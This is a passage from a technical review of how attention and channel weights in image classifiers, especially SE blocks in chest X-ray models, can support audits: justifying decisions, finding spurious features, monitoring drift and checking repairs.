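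One experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that an attention branch network (ABN) based on ResNet-152 had misclassified. For each one, a person redrew the attention map to highlight the labelled object, and the network then classified the photograph again with the new map. In one case, the original map highlighted a football and the network predicted "soccer ball". Moving the highlight to the dog beside it changed the prediction to "Dalmatian", the photograph's label.

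| Error on the 1,000 photographs | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| Top-5 | 19.0 | 15.8 |

The edits corrected 168 of the 1,000 answers, so changing the spatial map alone can change this network's decision. But the map's influence is weak. Most answers stayed wrong even though a person who knew the label had pointed to the object, and the right class was already among the top five for 810 photographs.

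Even the 168 corrections are hard to interpret without a control. Every photograph began with a wrong answer, so an edit could not increase the top-1 error. Random changes to the maps might also have corrected some answers. Mitsuhara and colleagues did not report how many correct answers similar edits would make wrong.

They next trained networks to reproduce edited maps. The training penalised the distance between the network's map $M$ and the edited map $M'$,

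$$\gamma\,\lVert M' - M\rVert_2,$$

in addition to the usual classification errors, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For ImageNet, 43 people edited 30,917 maps from the 100 classes with the worst performance. The top-1 error on those classes fell only from 31.16 to 30.88 per cent. That network contained SE blocks as well as the attention branch, but people edited only the branch's spatial map.

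The gains were larger on a small set of bird photographs. Accuracy rose from 31.68 to 37.42 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but only from 71.68 to 72.07 per cent for one already trained on ImageNet. Human maps therefore seem to help most when the network has had little else to learn from.

Mitsuhara and colleagues also computed deletion and insertion scores for the ABN's own maps. CBAM's spatial maps have not yet had this kind of direct test. The table shows the scores for the bird photographs and for retinal scans, written as deletion/insertion. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

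| Images and network | Grad-CAM | ABN's own map | ABN's own map after training on human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 0.07 / 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 0.13 / 0.48 | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.58 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.07 / 0.63 | 0.06 / 0.68 |
| Retinas, ResNet-18 | 0.31 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.87 |
| Retinas, ResNet-34 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.88 |
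| Retinas, ResNet-50 | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.89 |

Before the extra training, the network's own map did better than Grad-CAM on birds with the two larger networks and worse in the other four cases. After the training, it did better on insertion in all six cases but on deletion in only three. An auditor could not have known in advance which map to trust. The training also changed the networks, and if the Grad-CAM maps came from plain ResNets, part of each difference comes from the network rather than the map.

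### Attention trained on regions that people marked

Linsley and colleagues had collected human maps on a much larger scale a year earlier. Players of an online game painted the parts of a photograph most useful for recognising the object, while a neural network tried to identify it from those parts alone. The 1,235 participants produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

The maps seem to mark useful evidence. In a separate experiment, 60 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best performance when shown only the 6 per cent of pixels that players had marked as most important. Another 60 people, who were shown the regions that attract the eye when there is no task, needed the full image to reach theirs.

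Linsley and colleagues trained a module called GALA (global-and-local attention) on these maps. It computes a score $g_c$ for each channel, as an SE block does, and a score $S(i,j)$ for each position, then combines them into a separate multiplier for every value:

$$A_c(i,j) = \tanh\big(a_c\,(g_c + S(i,j)) + m_c\,g_c\,S(i,j)\big).$$

The learned numbers $a_c$ and $m_c$ control how much each channel adds or multiplies the two scores. Because tanh outputs values between −1 and 1, the module can reverse the sign of a response as well as shrink it.

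Four versions of ResNet-50, trained on about 329,000 images, gave the following results. The last column measures how well the network's features predict the human maps, on a scale where 100 is the average agreement between people.

| Network | Top-1 error (%) | Match with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68 | 43.61 |
| With SE blocks | 66.17 | 64.36 |
| With GALA | 53.90 | 64.21 |
| With GALA, trained on human maps | 49.29 | 88.56 |

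Training on human maps reduced the error by 4.61 points. Coarse boxes around the objects did not help as much, and neither did applying the human maps to a ResNet-50 without the module. Among the early studies, this is the best evidence that human guidance of attention can improve a network.

The match with human maps measures plausibility. The SE network and the unguided GALA network matched the human maps about equally well, but their errors differed by more than 12 points, so a better match alone does not indicate better use of the evidence. Linsley and colleagues did not remove the highlighted regions to test whether decisions depended on them.

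Human guidance also did not specify which channels the module should use. Training compared the human map with one number per position, the square root of the sum of the module's squared multipliers over all channels. This number ignores signs, so multipliers of 0.9 and −0.9 count the same. An auditor can expect the trained module to be active in the right places, but its channel scores are no easier to interpret than before.

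### CAMAL

*CAMAL*, from May 2026, trains networks with segmentation masks, which mark the exact outline of the object in each image. What it calls attention is a Grad-CAM heat map for the true class, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a heat map $H$ and a mask $M$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, it calculates the average heat inside and outside the object:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}.$$

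Training then minimises the usual classification error plus $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the masks count.

The experiments covered six architectures and three image datasets: breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. For ResNet-18 on pets, the overlap between heat map and object rose from 10.8 per cent with ordinary training to 67.2 per cent. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, though some differences were small. For a vision transformer on pets, average accuracy fell from 86.6 to 84.0 per cent.

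Training that rewards overlap is almost certain to increase it, so removing and inserting pixels is the more informative test. The change in the area under each confidence curve depends heavily on what is being compared.

| *CAMAL* compared with | Area under removal curve | Area under insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training on regions from CLIP | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

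Other researchers have used heat maps from CLIP, a model that links images and text, as a substitute for masks that is easier to obtain. The improvement given in the paper's abstract is over this baseline, but training on CLIP's regions gave very poor heat maps, with an overlap of only 2.5 per cent for ResNet-18 on pets. Comparison with ordinary training is a fairer measure of the masks' effect, and it shows a modest gain in faithfulness. Part of that gain could come from the networks becoming more sensitive to missing pixels, since each map is tested on its own network.

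These results do not apply to the weights of attention modules. EfficientNet-B0, one of the six architectures, contains SE blocks, but *CAMAL* did not measure their channel weights or set targets for them. Training may have changed those weights along with the rest of the network.

### Removing a direction instead of a channel

An auditor who has found a spurious feature may want to remove it without retraining. Lowering a channel's weight could be enough if the feature occupies only that channel, but channel weights are the wrong tool if the feature is a direction, meaning a combination of channels. Suppose again that later layers read concept A from $u_1+u_2$ and concept B from $u_1-u_2$, and that $u_1=5$ and $u_2=1$. Removing B while keeping A means changing both responses to 3, which requires channel weights of 0.6 and 3. A sigmoid can't produce a weight of 3 because its output never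 exceeds 1, and another image would need different weights.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, suppress directions in a finished classifier. They first break the responses of its last hidden layer into a small number of non-negative concept vectors for each class. They then look at misclassified images and ask how the responses would have to change to correct the answer. A concept is suspect if this change tends to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly chosen that class. For responses $a$, suspect concepts $w_k$ and their strengths $u_k$, the edit is

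$$a' = a - \sum_{k}u_k\,w_k,$$

followed by rescaling $a'$ to the original length of $a$.

They tested the method on three standard image datasets, each with a known spurious feature. Results were mixed on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour correlates with its class in training. The table below covers the other two. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, 95 per cent of which appear on the matching background in training. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which correlates with gender in the training data. The worst group is the combination of class and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy, such as one kind of bird on the wrong background.

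| Images and edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no edit | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds, suspect concepts removed | 86.4 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8 ± 1.4 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA, no edit | 95.3 ± 0.1 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| CelebA, suspect concepts removed | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1 ± 1.2 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

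On Waterbirds, removing the suspect concepts raised accuracy on the worst group by 17.9 points and removing random ones did not, so the choice of concepts mattered there. But removing random concepts also produced more than half of the gain in overall accuracy. On CelebA, removing the suspect concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points, but the random control varied too much between runs for the comparison to be conclusive.

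The removed CelebA concepts corresponded mainly to hair shape and length, and only weakly to gender. An auditor could easily have reported that the edit removed gender from the decision, when it had removed only some features associated with gender. Vitry and colleagues warn that a spurious feature may be mixed with useful ones across several concepts, so that suppressing it also weakens the useful ones.

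Other methods have done much more harm. P-ClArC learns a direction for an unwanted feature and removes it from every image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls the harm that such edits can do to images without the feature "collateral damage". *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that P-ClArC narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the spurious pattern but reduced overall accuracy to "unacceptable levels".

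One remedy is to make the edit only when the unwanted feature is present. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) did this for artefacts such as skin markers and plasters in medical photographs, and it outperformed P-ClArC in various tests. The method fails when its detector misses the artefact, and it can still damage valid evidence in the images it edits. A channel edit could also be conditional, but it would need the same kind of detector, because a channel weight does not indicate whether the artefact is present.

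## Which audit tasks can the weights support?

An auditor may need to justify a single decision, find a spurious feature, monitor a system in use, or check that a repair worked. Channel weights are most useful for monitoring and for narrowing the search for a spurious feature, because just knowing that a weight has changed helps with both. An auditor can't use them to justify a decision or confirm a repair without other measurements. Most of the evidence on these tasks comes from heat maps and similar methods, so it applies to channel weights only by analogy.

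### Justifying one decision

To justify a decision, an auditor has to show what put the winning class ahead of its competitor. Channel weights alone aren't enough for this. If the network ends in averaging and a linear classifier, the auditor can use the contributions $w_c s_c u_c$ and confirm the largest ones by ablation.

Raw channel weights are part of the network's own calculation, but this alone does not show that they explain its decisions best. Jia and colleagues propose the native-readout hypothesis, which holds that an explanation tends to be more faithful when it is read from quantities the network itself uses to reach its decision than when it reconstructs importance from outside. But on the wafer maps, RISE, which treats the network as a black box, beat every method that they had matched to an architecture. They conclude that native readout helps to pair explanations with networks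 but does not guarantee the most faithful result.

Even an exact explanation can't show that a decision is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital. One of them, a DenseNet-121, ends in averaging and a linear layer, so the values of its Grad-CAM map before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The map only spreads the score over the image, so it isn't independent evidence that the score is right. The same is true of a list of channel contributions, which adds up to the same total.

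Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps could still reveal the DenseNet's mistakes. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, compared with a map of uniform brightness. At the hospital that supplied the training data, about 64 per cent of the DenseNet's reported findings were wrong according to the labels. When a correct finding was paired at random with a wrong one, the correct finding had the more concentrated map only 48 per cent of the time. It had the larger margin, meaning the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting it, 65 per cent of the time. Software had extracted these labels from written reports, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been correct. But the maps were also little help in spotting errors at Stanford, where radiologists had supplied the labels.

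Agreement with a doctor cannot replace these tests. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared Grad-CAM maps and the built-in maps of an attention-gated network with the places where five radiologists looked. On one measure, Grad-CAM came close to the agreement between radiologists. This result concerns how plausible the maps are to people, not how faithfully they reflect the network's decisions.

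### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains three provisions on explaining and overseeing high-risk systems. None of them requires channel weights, heat maps or any other particular method.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's technical means of providing information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It mentions available interpretation tools but doesn't name any.

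Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A list of 15,104 channel weights would probably not be clear to a patient or a job applicant.

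Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An X-ray classifier would normally come under the Act as a medical device, through product-safety law, so a patient could not usually rely on Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

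### Finding a spurious feature

Many documented cases of shortcut learning involve chest X-rays. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes pneumonia classifiers that relied on the metal tokens in different hospitals' X-rays. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds other shortcuts, including the hospital an image came from, chest drains, and left/right markers. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects drains finds patients they have already diagnosed.

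Channel weights can expose such a feature only if they change when it appears and the change indicates that the decision depends on it. The first condition is much easier to meet. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a network's internal features may reveal the scanner or hospital even if the network does not rely on that information. Changing only the suspected cue in an image gives better evidence of whether the decision depends on it.

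Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a flaw themselves, so that they know the right answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which were used to judge bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background in the same way. They then compared networks that had learned to use one of these signals with normal networks that ignored all three.

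The table gives results for the tag in the hand X-rays. Each figure is an average similarity between two maps, where 1 means identical. "Biased" means that the network had learned to use the tag.

| Comparison | Plain gradient map | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network's map of a tagged image, against the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.61 |
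| Biased and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the biased network used it, but they also tended to mark it for the normal network, which didn't use it, so a bright tag is weak evidence of dependence. Dependence on the tag is even harder to detect from untagged images alone. The plain gradient maps of the two networks differed on those images, but an auditor usually has only one network and cannot make that comparison. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed dependence on the blurred background.

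Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who didn't know about the possible spurious signals, the median rating for the biased classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who did know, only users of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chose in advance, rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

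*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that, on two image datasets, explanations often contained substantial information about a network's dependence on planted signals, but in a form that people often could not perceive. This is one reason to analyse channel weights with software, since a statistical test can detect small shifts across thousands of numbers that no one would notice by eye.

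Neither study tested SE weights, but the same design would work for them. Researchers could train one SE-ResNet-50 on X-rays with a planted tag and another on X-rays without it, then show both networks the same images with and without the tag. The weights would be informative if they changed much more in the biased network. They might well change in both, because a channel that responds to lettering alters the averages from which the block computes its weights, whether or not the classifier uses that channel.

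Heat maps can also miss features that a network recognises well. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared the maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but the brightest point of its map fell inside the correct outline 29.4 per cent less often than a point chosen by a radiologist. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network scored 0.969 out of 1 on a measure of detection, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that the fault could lie with the network or with the maps. In either case, an auditor who used the maps to check whether the network depended on tubes could easily miss that dependence.

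If the auditor already suspects a visible feature, the best-supported test is to add and remove it. Otherwise, concept-based methods can suggest candidate features. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a concept it called "wiring" was among the most important when a model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The images that activated this concept most showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent examines the five X-rays that most activate a feature and judges whether it marks a spurious cue, such as a drain or text printed on the image. An auditor could use the same procedure to screen the channels whose weights differ most between two hospitals.

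### Monitoring a deployed system

People monitoring a network usually don't know the correct answers, but they could use logged weights to detect a change in the images, for instance after a hospital buys a new scanner. The network already computes the weights, and storing all 15,104 of them for an SE-ResNet-50 takes about 60 kilobytes per image at four bytes each.

Let $\bar s_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the average and standard deviation of a channel's weight on images from the period when engineers tested the system. If the weight averages $\hat s_c$ over $n$ new images, the size of the shift is

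$$t_c = \frac{\hat s_c - \bar s_c}{\sigma_c/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose a channel's weight used to average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and it averages 0.63 over 400 images from the new scanner. A difference of 0.03 would be well within normal variation for a single image, but over 400 images it gives a $t_c$ of 6, which is very unlikely to be chance. However, with 15,104 channels, about 41 would have a $t_c$ above 3 or below −3 even if nothing had changed, assuming the averages are normally distributed. An engineer should set the alarm level by checking how many channels exceed it in ordinary batches.

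Engineers could instead log the channel averages that an SE block receives. The block computes its weights only from these averages, so the averages capture at least as much about the images as the weights do. The averages can also change while the weights stay almost the same, for example when a sigmoid is saturated. Logging them takes no more resources and also works in networks without SE blocks. The weights would be a better choice only if they happened to leave out irrelevant variation, which engineers would have to test.

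A shift in the logged weights does not show whether the network has become less accurate, because a new scanner, a disease outbreak or a change in patients' ages could each shift the same weights. The log would also miss some failures. If doctors adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, many of the network's answers would become wrong even though the images and weights stayed the same.

The hospital study by Chapagai and colleagues shows how hard such shifts are to interpret, although it measured heat maps rather than SE weights. When they moved the DenseNet from the training hospital to Stanford, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. In Hanoi, the same happened for four of ten. The average over all findings did not shift clearly at either place, because the hospitals had different mixtures of findings. The maps from the second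 network, a vision transformer, became more concentrated on the chest in some comparisons and less in others.

The maps were also little help in deciding which answers to distrust. The table shows the share of the DenseNet's reported findings that were wrong, before and after discarding half of them.

| Findings kept | Training hospital: wrong (%) | Hanoi: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6 | 56.6 |
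| Half with the most concentrated maps | 64.8 | 50.3 |
| Half with the largest margins | not given | 42.1 |

In Hanoi, correct findings tended to have more concentrated maps, but at the training hospital they had a slight tendency to have less concentrated ones. An error detector trained on data from the training hospital therefore did slightly worse in Hanoi when it used the maps. The same could happen to a rule based on channel weights, so engineers would have to check any such rule with labelled cases from each new hospital.

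Margins were the most reliable warning overall, but only modestly so, and they could not correct thresholds that no longer suited the hospital. At Stanford, the DenseNet still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (edema) well above most others, but it flagged less than 1 per cent of these cases, compared with 42 per cent at the training hospital. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before use. An alarm from the logged weights would be a good reason to collect one.

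Sharply focused attention should not reassure a monitor either. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied three vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Over 3,090 questions, the number of separate areas the attention covered had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001). In one case, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar. Its attention concentrated on a single region, but it failed to identify the dog's red collar and answered "No".

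When Mann and colleagues hid the 30 per cent of image patches with the most attention, PaliGemma's accuracy fell by 11.3 points and LLaVA's by 8.2. Attention can therefore mark regions that the model needs, but it doesn't show whether the model has interpreted them correctly.

Mann and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict errors from the models' internal states. On a test of whether objects were present, these classifiers scored between 0.74 and 0.97, while measures of attention focus scored 0.50, which is chance. On two other sets of questions, the classifiers beat the model's own confidence in only three of six comparisons. These results concern softmax attention in transformers, so they do not rule out a useful warning signal in SE weights, but they suggest testing any such signal against the model's confidence.

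### Checking a repair

Channel weights generally cannot confirm that engineers have stopped a network from using a hospital marker, because changes in the weights need not match changes in the network's dependence on the marker. If the engineers retrain only the final linear classifier, every SE block receives the same inputs as before and computes the same weights, even if the repair worked. If they lower a channel's weight by hand, the lower weight confirms only that they made the edit. If they retrain the whole network, the channel may come to respond to something else, so its old and new weights may not be comparable.

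Comparing the network's answers before and after the repair is more reliable. Adebayo and colleagues define a "spurious score" that suits this purpose. For a marker that favours class $y$, it is the probability that adding the marker switches the answer to $y$, counting only images that the network assigned to another class:

$$\mathrm{SC}_y = P\big(f(x+\text{marker}) = y \;\big|\; f(x)\neq y\big).$$

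A network counted as biased if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal. A repair should lower the score on images that the engineers did not use to design the repair.

The score needs an accompanying check that the network still detects the disease, because a network that always predicts "healthy" would have a spurious score of zero. *RoentMod* (2025) offers a way to check this by adding signs of disease to existing chest X-rays and measuring how much the predictions change. After repair, the network should respond less to the marker than before and at least as much to the disease.

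*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an edit that Zhang made to the features of a pathology model. The edit reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, where 0.5 is chance, while accuracy for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. It evidently removed most of the easily readable information about the hospital. But the figures do not show how much the model's decisions had depended on that information, so they cannot measure how much the edit improved those decisions.

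### A worked audit of an X-ray classifier

A hypothetical SE-ResNet-50 labels chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "healthy". One of the hospitals that supplied its training images treats unusually sick patients and places a metal marker in the corner of each X-ray. An auditor suspects that the network treats the marker as a sign of pneumonia. Here, the margin is the pneumonia score minus the healthy score, so the network answers "pneumonia" when the margin is positive.

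The auditor takes 200 X-rays with the marker and makes a copy of each with the marker digitally removed. They also make a control copy of each with an equally large patch retouched in another corner, in case the network reacts to the retouching itself. They run all three versions through the network and record every channel weight and margin.

Next, the auditor looks for channels whose weights respond to the marker. For each channel, they average the difference in its weight between the marked and unmarked versions, then divide by the standard deviation of that weight across ordinary images. They do this on half of the pairs and keep the other half for the ablations, since some channels will stand out by chance.

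Suppose 12 channels shift by more than one standard deviation but hardly shift in the control copies. The auditor then changes the weights of these 12 channels in both versions of each remaining image and lets the later blocks recompute their own weights. The table gives invented average margins.

| Change to the network | Margin with marker | Margin without marker | Effect of marker |
|---|---|---|---|
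| None | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 weights fixed at their averages on unmarked images | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 weights set to zero | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 12 random weights in the same blocks set to zero | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

In the first row, removing the marker lowers the margin by 1.6 on average, so the network depends on the marker. The auditor did not need the channel weights to establish this.

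The weights helped to find where the marker's effect passes through the network. Setting the 12 channels found this way to zero reduces the marker's effect on the margin from 1.6 to 0.3, whereas zeroing 12 random channels makes almost no difference. Fixing the weights at their averages reduces the effect only to 1.3, so most of it comes from the channels' responses rather than from changes in their weights.

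With other numbers, the auditor would have to draw other conclusions:

| Weights change with the marker | Margin changes with the marker | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The decisions depend on the marker, and the channels whose weights changed are worth ablating. |
| No | Yes | The decisions depend on the marker, but the weights do not reveal how. |
| Yes | No | The network responds to the marker, but there is no evidence that these decisions depend on it. |
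| No | No | There is no evidence that this marker matters for these images. |

If the weights and the margin both change but ablating the channels doesn't remove the effect, the signal probably reaches the decision by another route, such as the shortcut or other channels. If the ablation does remove the effect, those channels carry it, but they may not respond only to the marker. A channel that responds to any small bright object might also help detect real disease, so the auditor has to check the ablated network's accuracy on unmarked X-rays before recommending the ablation as a repair.

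The auditor can measure how often the marker changes the network's answer by pasting it onto X-rays from other hospitals. If the network classifies 150 of them as healthy, and 60 of those as "pneumonia" once the marker is added, the spurious score is 0.40. This is well below the 0.85 at which Adebayo and colleagues called a network biased, but it would be a serious fault in a hospital. The auditor can repeat the measurement on the same images after any repair.

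Even if removing the marker has no effect, the network may still rely on the hospital. The scanner's contrast or the way staff position patients could also identify the hospital, and both remain in the image after the marker is removed. Some cues may be invisible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. The auditor can't edit out a cue that nobody can see, and would instead need images of the same patients from two scanners, or correct diagnoses from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data.
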